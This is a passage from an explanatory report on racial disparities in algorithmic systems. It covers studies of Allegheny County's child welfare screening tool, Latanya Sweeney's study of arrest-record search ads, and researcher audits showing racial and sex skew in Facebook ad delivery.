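Cheng and colleagues imagined a rule under which the county investigated every report with a score of 15 or more and no others. Version 1 of the tool labeled those scores "high risk". They applied the rule to reports from August 2016 to May 2018, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law.

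In April 2022 the county told the researchers that the data contained errors, including faulty identification numbers for children, and sent them a new file. They repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). These are the corrected shares of children screened in:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
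|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result hardly changed, although the new file and stricter exclusions cut the number of post-launch records by almost a third. However, the original paper reported a rise of about 10 points in the overall screen-in rate after the launch, while the corrected rate was flat. The score was also more accurate than staff in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but staff were slightly more accurate in the new data (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

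The 17.9-point gap depends partly on the threshold. One reason for choosing 15 was to roughly match the number of children staff investigated, but in the corrected data the rule would select 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated 47%. A stricter rule, selecting only children the tool marked for mandatory investigation, would select 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The gap would then be 11.7 points, which is still larger than the one staff produced.

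The researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why staff departed from the score. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. One screener handled a report about a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The score was 20, but the screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody. In another case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the screener planned to override it.

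Five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, and one described many of the reports about Black families as "bogus". If Black families have more contact with public agencies, giving less weight to records of that contact would narrow the racial gap even when the screener wasn't thinking about race. These interviews suggest why staff narrowed the gap but can't establish it, because they took place about three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool.

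### How a score can narrow one gap and widen another

A hypothetical county receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children. Sixty of the reports about Black children and 40 of those about white children have high scores. The first two columns show the share of reports in each score group that the county investigates.

| | High scores (Black / white) | Low scores (Black / white) | All Black | All white | Gap |
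|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the score | 60% / 45% | 40% / 35% | 52% | 39% | 13 points |
| Staff with the score | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| Score alone | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Without the score, staff investigate Black families more often than white families at the same level of risk. When staff see the score, they investigate Black and white families with the same score at the same rate, which removes that part of the racial gap. The remaining 8-point gap arises because a larger share of Black children have high scores. This gap grows as staff follow the score more closely, and it reaches 20 points when the score alone determines who is investigated.

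The example doesn't establish whether the 8-point gap is bias, which depends on whether the higher scores reflect greater danger. It does show that a gap can narrow even when staff investigate more Black families. In this county, staff with the score investigate more families of both races, but the increase is larger for white families.

### Before and after the launch

The most detailed before-and-after study is the July 2026 paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Two of its three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract and still work with the county. They also disclose interests in a data analytics consultancy. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, discloses no such ties.

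The study covers 79,725 reports made between January 2010 and September 2019 that staff were free to screen in or out. A report counts as Black if it lists at least one Black child, and as white if it lists at least one white child and no Black children. Before the county adopted the tool, staff screened in Black reports 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap was 3.3 points smaller afterwards, a fall of nearly a third.

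The method is called difference-in-differences. It calculates the change in the screen-in rate for each group, then subtracts one change from the other:

effect on the gap = (Black after − Black before) − (white after − white before)

Anything that changed both rates equally, such as a general shortage of investigators, cancels out. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. It would give a wrong answer if something else affected Black and white families differently at the same time, such as the opioid crisis, which mainly hit white communities. The researchers therefore adjusted for drug and alcohol concerns, the type of allegation, who made the report, and the number and ages of the children.

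After these adjustments, the gap among reports with the same risk score was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points, or 48%, after its launch. The gap fell most, by 6.0 points from 9.2, among reports that scored 18 to 20, most of which the tool sends for investigation by default. The researchers think the default was important because it limited individual judgement. Among the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports in each period, racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the launch.

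To estimate the unwarranted part of the gap, the researchers compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Their proxy for that potential was placement in foster care within six months of being left at home. The unwarranted gap was about 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 points afterwards, so most of it remained.

There are several reasons to doubt the exact size of the effect:

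- The overall gap fell sharply in the year of the launch but later widened again. It stayed smaller only among the highest-risk reports.
- The gap happened to be unusually small in the quarter just before the launch. Measured against that quarter alone, the tool appears to have had no effect. Stapleton and colleagues' figures, which begin in 2015 and count children instead of reports, show a fall of less than one point.
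- An evaluation commissioned by the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), found that screen-in rates had been falling before the launch, and faster for Black children. If that had continued, the gap would have narrowed anyway. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in their longer run of data.
- Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change in screening linked to the timing of the launch. But Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists two: the county required fewer preliminary visits to families with young children, and call screeners began recommending decisions to their supervisors.

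The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore strongest among the highest-risk reports. A general trend or a change in procedure could explain this pattern only if it had affected those reports most.

### Removals and mistakes

The tool may also have narrowed the racial gap in how often courts removed children from their homes. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those about white children to lead to a removal within three months. That gap was large, since only about 5% of all reports led to a removal in that time. It shrank by 1.9 points after the launch.

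For a stricter test, Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports of abuse as a control group, because the county must investigate them whatever the score. If some wider change had narrowed the racial gap in removals, the gap should have narrowed among these reports too. Subtracting the change in the control group left a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48% of the original gap. This estimate is less certain than the one for screening. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to roughly zero.

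Investigators and caseworkers don't see the score, so any effect on removals presumably came from changing which families the county investigated. The researchers then checked whether staff made fewer mistakes. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all discretionary reports.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
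| Investigated, no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The researchers call the first row false negatives and the other two false positives. The percentages are shares of all reports, so they are not false negative and false positive rates in the usual sense. Every figure fell for both Black and white children, and the researchers conclude that the tool probably made both groups better off.

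The fall in false negatives is the weaker part of that evidence, because removals also became rarer after abuse reports, which the tool could not have affected. They fell from 5.8% to 4.3% of reports about white children and from 10.7% to 8.6% of reports about Black children. If courts were removing fewer children in general, fewer screened-out children would have been removed even if staff had become no better at choosing which reports to investigate. The fall in false positives is more persuasive, because the same trend would have increased the number of investigations that ended without a removal. Among the highest-risk reports, however, more investigations ended without a removal than before, as one would expect when the default is to investigate.

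### More cases opened on white families

The 2019 evaluation, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, had already found that the benefits differed by race. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. The share of these decisions that were accurate rose from 42.9% to 46.6%, or about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. The improvement for Black children faded over time. Staff also wrongly screened out about 11 more children a month, about two-thirds of them Black, but this increase could be due to chance.

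The county reported in its summary that the tool had reduced the racial gap in case openings, which are decisions after an investigation to keep working with a family. It explained that it had opened more cases on white children, while staff had screened in Black children at a slightly lower rate than before.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, objected that the remedy for disparity was "treating black families more like white families, not the other way around" (NCCPR, 2019). It also questioned the accuracy figures. Investigators couldn't see a family's score, but they knew that a widely praised algorithm had probably prompted their visit, which could have made them more reluctant to close a case.

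The group is right that the narrower gap brought Black families little relief. In the corrected data, staff screened in about half of Black children both before and after the launch. But the group also assumes that the additional cases on white families were unnecessary. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to miss abuse when the child was white. If call screeners had been making the same mistake, investigating more white families could have protected children. Case openings cannot show whether the additional cases were needed, because the same agency decides which cases to open. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves warn that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment among Black or white children.

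Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared the period before the county used any tool with October 2019 to March 2021, when it was using later versions. The racial gap in screening was narrower in the later period but still significant. Among children whom staff investigated at their discretion, the share removed from home within 180 days fell from 8.7% to 5.0% for Black children and from 7.3% to 5.9% for white children. The difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

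Those figures are hard to credit to the tool alone. The later period included the first year of COVID-19, and the county had also changed other policies. Removals fell by a third after both abuse reports and discretionary reports. The racial comparison is more favourable to the tool, because most racial gaps in outcomes after abuse reports stayed the same or widened.

The county's undated web page *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* makes larger claims than either evaluation. According to the page, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 83% among the highest-risk reports and the gap in removals by 73%. The corresponding figures in Rittenhouse and colleagues' published paper are 65% and 48%. The two removal figures are not directly comparable, because the county counted only investigated reports, as did an April 2024 draft by Rittenhouse,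 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), whereas the published paper also counts reports that were not investigated.

### How staff respond to the number

Staff often override the tool's default recommendation to investigate. Whether this helps or harms families depends on which recommendations they override. Judges who overrode risk scores sometimes widened the racial gap.

From August 2016 until late 2017, a technical fault caused Allegheny County's tool to show wrong scores for some reports. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, the tool brought staff decisions closer to the scores overall, but staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. This suggests that they were still using other information. But the fault affected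 few reports and the wrong scores were usually close to the right ones, so the study doesn't show that staff would catch every serious error.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from outside Allegheny County. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an unnamed county. Vaithianathan and her colleagues had built that county's tool, which, like Allegheny's, scored the risk of removal from 1 to 20. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult the score but were free to ignore it. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

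The researchers linked the cases to hospital records so they could measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the benefit apparently came from choosing different families to investigate. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed staff to focus more on the current allegation and recent changes in the family.

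Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even at similar risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect a resulting increase in harm. However, Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the study could have missed an increase. The racial gap in harm also halved, but that result was not statistically significant.

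Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better on both child safety and equity than the score alone would have. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that staff limited the disparity in Allegheny County. However, the racial gap in the trial narrowed among low-risk Black children, with no default in place, while the largest change in Allegheny County was among high-risk reports, which did have a default.

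Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what caseworkers said about a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. They transcribed recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, with access to the score again assigned at random. Caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they said the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases where a high score changed a decision.

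The caseworkers did not object to the tool in principle, but they mostly used it when it agreed with them, which limits both the good and the harm a score can do. The county had only just introduced it, so they may have come to rely on it more later. The transcripts came from a larger randomised trial of the tool, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. According to Grimon and Mills, disruption from COVID-19 and the trial's design left it too small to detect effects on children.

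### The rest of the system, and other places

Call screening is only one of the points where racial gaps can arise, and a screening tool cannot change who gets reported. Black people are 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of its maltreatment reports involve a Black child.

Research in Michigan gives an idea of how much disparity people produce at the later stages. Jason Baron and his co-authors (2026), as quoted by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They attributed up to 19% of this disparity to call screeners, so a tool that made screening even-handed would still leave at least four-fifths of the disparity. Baron's group measured potential for maltreatment by whether the agency investigated the child again within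 six months, which may depend on race. If people report Black families more readily, this method would overstate the danger to Black children and so understate the disparity. The group later extended the analysis to national data and found similar patterns.

Several governments have dropped such tools or plans for them. Oregon's Department of Human Services was reported in 2022 to have stopped using one after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for another, partly because of worries about racial equity. Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped tools from private companies after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how the tools worked. Los Angeles then turned to the AFST's developers for a new one, according to Cheng and colleagues.

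Eiermann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many US counties, including most major metropolitan areas, now use predictive tools in child protection. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn these counties not to assume they will get Allegheny County's results, which seem to depend heavily on the default for high scores. The size of the existing gap matters too. Where staff already treat families with equal scores alike, there is no such disparity for a score to remove, and following it more closely could widen the overall gap.

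## Arrest-record ads shown for searches of Black-associated names

COMPAS and the AFST predict something about the person they score, whereas Google's ad system predicts which ad a searcher will click, whether or not the ad's implication is true. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard University, came across the effects of this system when a colleague, Adam Tanner, was in her office looking for one of her old papers. He typed her name into a search engine, and an ad appeared that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?"

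The advertiser was Instant Checkmate, which sells background reports compiled from public records. Sweeney paid the fee and found that the company had no arrest record for anyone with her name. A search for Tanner's name brought up an ad from the same company, but the ad didn't mention arrests. After hours of searches, Tanner concluded that the arrest ads appeared for Black-sounding names. Sweeney did not believe him and designed a study to test his conclusion.

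Her early searches suggested that the arrest ads did not depend on whether Instant Checkmate had an arrest record under the name searched. The company had arrest records under the names Kristen Sparrow and Kristen Lindquist, but none of its ads appeared for either name. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral ads, although the company had arrest records under all three names. These examples were hand-picked, and the study does not report how many of its names had arrest records.

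### How Sweeney chose the names

Instant Checkmate's ads appeared when someone searched for an exact first and last name, so Sweeney needed the full names of real people. She took first names from two earlier studies in which economists had used Massachusetts and California birth records to find names much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. She added Latanya and Latisha, and dropped Diamond because too many of the search results for it were not people. The final list had 62 first names, half Black-associated and half white-associated.

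To find people with these names, she searched Google for a first name and a degree, such as "Ebony PhD", and looked up the first names on PeekYou, a site that compiles information about people's online presence. This produced 2,184 full names, 835 with Black-associated first names and 1,349 with white-associated ones.

Sweeney then looked at pictures of these people online and could classify 1,428 of them by race. Of those with Black-associated names, 88% appeared Black, and of those with white-associated names, 96% appeared white. A few names were poor indicators of race. Only 48% of the Jamals and 50% of the Leroys appeared Black.

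Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's history before each search so earlier searches would not affect the results. The searches produced 5,337 ads, 84% of them on Reuters.com. Instant Checkmate had more ads than any other company. It was the only one of the four largest advertisers to use the word "arrest" in its ads, although its main competitors also sold criminal histories.

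These are the wordings of its ads, as they would appear for someone called Jane Doe:

| Wording | Reuters.com | Google.com |
|---|---|---|
| "Located: Jane Doe" (neutral) | 382 | 33 |
| "Jane Doe: Truth", followed by "Arrests and Much More" | 195 | 52 |
| "Jane Doe, Arrested?" | 176 | 200 |
| "We found Jane Doe", followed by "Search Arrests, Address, Phone" | 96 | 24 |
| Other wordings that mention arrests or a criminal record | 132 | 112 |
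| Other neutral wordings | 145 | 11 |
| Total | 1,126 | 432 |

### What the searches brought up

On Reuters.com, Instant Checkmate's ads mentioned arrest more often when the name was Black-associated:

| Reuters.com | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate ads | 488 | 638 |
| Arrest ads | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Neutral ads | 197 (40%) | 330 (52%) |

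A chi-square test, which compares these counts with those expected if wording and name were unrelated, gave a statistic of 14.32. A gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001).

Google.com had fewer ads, but nearly all of them suggested an arrest:

| Google.com | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
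| Instant Checkmate ads | 366 | 66 |
| Ads suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |
| Neutral ads | 31 (8%) | 13 (20%) |

Here the chi-square was 7.71 (p < 0.01).

Sweeney's best-known figure is that a Black-associated name was 25% more likely than a white-associated name to get an arrest ad on Reuters.com. Among searches that brought up an Instant Checkmate ad, arrest ads appeared for 60% of Black-associated names and 48% of white-associated names. The ratio is 1.25, and the difference is about 11 percentage points before the percentages are rounded. Among all searches on Reuters.com, arrest ads appeared for 35% of Black-associated names and 23% of white-associated names, a ratio of about 1.5.

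The same calculation for Google.com gives 40% and 4%, but that tenfold gap is less reliable. Several white-associated first names, including Emily and Jack, brought up no public-records ads from any company on Google.com but many on Reuters.com. Sweeney automated more than a third of her searches, and Google may have shown fewer ads for those.

In her counts for each name, a single wording accounts for the gap on Reuters.com. "Jane Doe, Arrested?" made up 24% of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-associated names (119 of 488) and 9% for white-associated names (57 of 638). The other arrest wordings were slightly less common for Black-associated names (35%) than for white-associated names (39%).

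There were many exceptions. On Reuters.com, the names with the highest rates of arrest ads were DeShawn (86%), Darnell (84%), and Jermaine and Dustin (both 81%), yet every Dustin whose picture Sweeney could classify appeared white. Dustin's rate on Google.com was 100%, but that was a single ad. Imani, a Black-associated name, had only eight ads on Reuters.com, and 75% of them were neutral. Of the Reuters.com ads for Latanya, the name that prompted the study, 42% mentioned arrest, less than the average for white-associated names.

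The significance test treats every ad as independent, even though ads for the same first name tended to be alike. A more cautious test treats each first name as one observation. The average rates on Reuters.com are then 59% for Black-associated names and 47% for white-associated names, a difference that would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005).

Sweeney compared her results with the 80% test for job discrimination by dividing the share of neutral ads for Black-associated names by the share for white-associated names. The ratio was 77% on Reuters.com (40/52) and 40% on Google.com (8/20), so both sites would have failed. The gap was about 12 percentage points on both sites, and Google.com's ratio was lower only because neutral ads were rarer there. The test is only a reference point, since the ads were not a hiring practice.

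The study measured how the ads varied with names, not with people's actual race. It can't show which ads appeared for the many Black Americans whose first names are equally common among white Americans. First names can also suggest class or age, and Sweeney did not match her two groups on either. However, among the people she found by searching for an advanced degree, 63% of the ads for Black-associated names still mentioned arrest, compared with 47% of those for white-associated names.

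### How Google chose an ad

An advertiser gave Google the search terms that should trigger its ad, one or more versions of the ad's text, and a bid, which was the most it would pay for a click. When someone searched for one of those terms, Google ran an automatic auction among the advertisers bidding on that term. An advertiser paid only if the searcher clicked on its ad, and on a site like Reuters.com Google shared the money with the site's owner.

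Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) explain in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* that Google considers an ad's quality score as well as its bid. The score depends heavily on how likely people are to click on the ad, and Google may stop showing an ad with a low score.

If an advertiser supplied several texts for the same search, Google also had to choose among them. According to Sweeney, it gave them equal weight at first, then gave more weight to those that attracted more clicks. The advertiser then got more visitors, and Google got paid more often.

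### Advertiser, platform or users

One possible explanation is that Instant Checkmate supplied arrest texts more often for Black-associated names. In a conference call in December 2012, its founders and their lawyer told Sweeney that the company gave Google the same texts for groups of last names and did not vary them by first name. The company later publicly denied racial profiling. But last names also correlate with race. In the 2010 census figures that Lambrecht and Tucker used, 53% of people named Jackson were Black, compared with 11% of people named Miller. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Instant Checkmate used different texts for different groups of last names, but if it did, a racial gap could have followed without anyone considering race.

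Google's own rules for choosing ads are another possible cause. Sweeney wondered whether the way Google stored ads for quick delivery favoured texts that it had already loaded. In a statement published by MIT Technology Review, Google denied racial profiling and said that advertisers choose the keywords that trigger their ads and that its policies forbid ads that "advocate against" a person or group. This addresses the charge of deliberate targeting but does not explain how Google chose among several texts for the same name.

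The gap could also have come from users' clicks. Salon (2013) gave the example of a racist employer who looks up job applicants and clicks on arrest ads more often when the name sounds Black. Worried friends or the people named in the ads might click too. A system that favors ads that get more clicks would then show arrest ads more often for those names.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small difference in clicking can grow. Google has an arrest text and a neutral text for Black-associated names and starts by showing each 50% of the time. People click the arrest text 1.2 times as often. After each round, the system multiplies the arrest text's weight by 1.2 and leaves the other weight unchanged, so after n rounds the arrest text's share is 1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1):

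| Rounds | Share of ads with the arrest text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 71.3% |
| 10 | 86.1% |

If people click both texts equally often for white-associated names, each text keeps a 50% share for those names. The size of the effect depends on the rule for updating the weights. If the system set each text's share in proportion to its click rate, the arrest text's share for Black-associated names would rise to 54.5% and stay there.

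Clicks could probably produce the pattern Sweeney found only if Google combined data from many people with the same first name or similar names. The ads responded to exact full names, and few people search for any one full name, so most names would attract too few clicks for Google to learn much. Her study could not establish whether Google combined data in this way.

Sweeney could see only the ads that reached her screen, not the texts Instant Checkmate had supplied for each name, its bids, or the number of clicks. A gap caused by the advertiser assigning texts unequally would have existed from the first day, whereas one caused by clicks would have widened over time. One search per name on each site could not distinguish between these explanations, and more than one explanation could be right. Before announcing her findings, she collected repeated results from 30 websites in case the ads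 changed, but the paper does not analyse them.

### What happened to the ads

All the arrest ads in the study came from one company over one month. By 25 March 2013 they had disappeared from Reuters.com, but Sweeney could still find them on other sites.

Arrest ads continued to appear in search results in some form. In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Instant Checkmate and a related company, TruthFinder, of telling people that someone had a criminal or arrest record when the record was only a traffic ticket. On the agency's blog, Gressin gave the example of a Google or Bing search for "John Smith" that brings up an ad saying "Check John Smith's Arrests". People who bought a report often found no arrests in it. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Background Checkers for Inaccurate, Free Reports* (2023) put the proposed penalty at $5.8 million. The charges concerned accuracy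 and the handling of reports, not race.

According to the FTC, Instant Checkmate, which settled charges over its practices in 2014, had marketed its reports to landlords and employers. Its ads could therefore have reached an employer looking up an applicant, the kind of customer the company wanted. Sweeney's study did not measure whether anyone lost out on a job or a home because of the ads.

### A test from the advertiser's side

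Lambrecht and Tucker learned more about the system by buying ads themselves, as other researchers have done on social media. In 2019 they combined Sweeney's 62 first names with 14 common last names, dropped three that belonged to well-known people, and ran a separate Google campaign for each of the remaining 865 names. Every campaign used the same ad about federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 per click.

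After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black-associated names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white-associated names. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this gap to Google taking longer to detect that people were not interested in the ad when it ran on Black-associated names. Google displayed the ad an average of 88 times per white-associated name and 13 times per Black-associated name, because people searched for the Black-associated names less often. Google had reported a quality score for 95% of the white-name campaigns and 74% of the Black-name campaigns, and all of the scores were low. When the researchers adjusted for how often people searched for each name, the racial gap in eligibility was no longer statistically significant.

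They give a hypothetical example in which Google needs to show an ad to 100 people in each group before rejecting it. If the groups are 300 Black people and 3,000 white people, a third of the Black group will see the bad ad, compared with about 3% of the white group. This disparity can arise even if nobody discriminates and both groups click on ads in the same way.

The evidence for slow learning is good, but the experiment is less conclusive about clicks. Lambrecht and Tucker averaged click rates across campaigns and found them nearly identical, at 0.53% for Black-associated names and 0.56% for white-associated names. When they pooled all the displays instead, the rates were 1.1% and 0.7%. They prefer the averages because Google evaluates each campaign separately. Some of the gap in eligibility came from campaigns that Google never displayed. Without those campaigns, the eligibility figures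 were 19% and 11%.

An ad for government jobs also can't show how people respond to an ad about an arrest. Slow learning could explain Sweeney's results if most people disliked the arrest texts and Google took longer to drop them for rarer names. The biased-click explanation instead requires that people were especially likely to click those texts next to Black-associated names. Records of clicks on Instant Checkmate's ads could help determine which explanation is right, but neither study had them.

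Google also told Lambrecht and Tucker which other advertisers had appeared for the same searches. Seven years after Sweeney's study, ads from companies selling public records still appeared more often for Black-associated names. On average, 2.5 such companies competed for each Black-associated name and 2.0 for each white-associated name, and each company's ads appeared in about 18% of the available displays for Black-associated names and 10% for white-associated ones. These averages leave out 140 campaigns with too little search activity, most of them for Black-associated names. The data did not include the wording of the ads, so Lambrecht and Tucker could not tell whether "Arrested?" still appeared more often beside Black-associated names.

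## Experiments that trace racial skew to the ad platform

Sweeney's study left open whether the racial gap came from the texts Instant Checkmate supplied, from people's clicks, or from Google's predictions of who would click. Researchers who buy ads themselves can better separate these causes, because they know what they asked the platform to do. Most of these experiments took place on Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta.

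A Facebook advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook then decides which members of the audience see the ad. Researchers use "skew" to mean racial or sex differences that arise at this second stage.

### Same audience, different ads

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether an ad's content affects who sees it. They ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and varied only the wording, the picture and the linked page, so all the ads in a set faced the same competing advertisers and the same people online. The budgets had to be equal because budget also affects who sees an ad. When the researchers ran one ad with different budgets, the lowest-budget campaigns reached audiences that were over 55% male and the highest-budget campaigns reached audiences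 under 45% male, probably because women cost more to reach.

Facebook tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to compile and upload a list of about 900,000 white voters from two regions of the state and 890,000 Black voters from four others. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. About 10% of the ads reached people outside these regions, whose race the researchers could not infer.

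| Ad | Black share of viewers |
|---|---|
| Best albums of the year, all genres | 55% |
| Best country albums | 20% |
| Best hip-hop albums | 87% |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 28% |
| Jobs with taxi companies | 75% |
| Luxury homes to rent | 73% |
| Cheap houses for sale | 51% |

Some of the job ads were even more skewed by sex. The audience for the lumber ads was 90% male, and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female.

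The percentages are meaningful only in comparison with other ads in the same test. In the housing test, a generic ad that linked to Google's home page reached about the same share of Black users as the luxury rentals did. The ad for cheap houses was therefore the unusual one, because it reached relatively more white users.

The evidence of racial skew is stronger for housing ads than for job ads. Ali and colleagues ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions from which they drew Black and white voters, so that regional differences in taste would not be mistaken for racial ones. They did not do this for the job ads. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, whatever their race, the lumber ad would have seemed to favour white users. Local tastes could explain some of the 47-point gap between the lumber and taxi ads, but probably not all of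 it.

### Pictures that people could not see

Ali and colleagues tested whether skew arose because Facebook showed each ad evenly at first and then adjusted delivery according to who clicked. They used ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics and measured skew by sex, which Facebook reports directly. The skew was present from the start. When they swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women shown each ad reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

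They then took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent. Facebook displayed these as blank white squares, but a computer could still read the image data. Among all US users, the ads with invisible "male" pictures reached audiences that were roughly 60% male, compared with 45% for the "female" ones. The visible versions produced much the same results.

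Viewers could not have caused this difference by reacting to the pictures, because they all saw a white square. Facebook's software most likely classified each picture and predicted who would be interested. But users may still have contributed indirectly, since the software could have learned its predictions from what men and women had clicked on before. The researchers did not repeat the test for race. The racial skew in the music, job and housing ads fits the same explanation, but the evidence is less direct.

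### Pairing ads to rule out lawful explanations

A platform could defend the lumber result by saying it showed the ad to the people best qualified for the work. US law allows employers to select on qualifications but not on race or sex. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore compared ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women. If a platform considered only qualifications, both ads should have reached similar audiences.

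On Facebook, the audiences for such pairs differed by sex in ways that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so automated ad delivery may not inevitably produce it. They did not test for skew by race.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) adapted the design to race by advertising colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all of which offered online degrees and were not very selective. Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, was paired with Colorado State University, where 7% are.

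Each pair of ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and an audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. The researchers repeated every test with the regions swapped. They measured skew as

D = Black share of the for-profit ad's viewers − Black share of the public ad's viewers

If more Black users were online, or other advertisers were bidding more for white users, both shares would rise and D would stay near zero. With ads showing only a campus or logo, D was positive in all six tests and statistically significant in five. In one test of the Strayer pair, D was 7 percentage points.

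The researchers then used ads modelled on the colleges' own, showing a Black student for each for-profit college and a white student for each public one. In a test of the Strayer pair, D was now 11 points. The advertiser is partly responsible for such a gap because it chooses the picture, but Facebook decides how much the picture affects who sees the ad.

Pairing rules out several innocent explanations, but it does not prove that the remaining skew is illegal. Black users may be more familiar with Strayer or more likely to click on its ads, so Meta's prediction could be accurate. The researchers tried to limit such effects by choosing colleges without elite reputations and advertising them far from their campuses. They call the result discrimination, but their legal argument rests on disparate impact rather than intent.

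### What carries over to search ads

Google also ranks ads partly by how likely people are to click on them. The Facebook experiments therefore make it more plausible that Google's predictions produced Sweeney's results, even if Instant Checkmate supplied the same texts for every name. They cannot confirm it, because they measured racial differences in who Facebook showed an ad to, while Sweeney's study measured differences in which ads Google showed for different names, regardless of who was searching.

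The size of the Facebook gaps and the findings about pictures do not apply to the search ads, which were text. The timing of the skew may also differ, because Facebook's ads were skewed from the start, while Google, according to Sweeney, gave an advertiser's texts equal weight until clicks came in.

The method carries over better. A researcher could give Google the same two ad texts for both groups of names, one mentioning an arrest and one neutral, with equal bids, and record how often each text appeared over time. Lambrecht and Tucker ran a similar experiment with Google ads, but they used a single text about government jobs.

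### The settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the algorithms choosing who saw housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, including race (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Meta settled the same month and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

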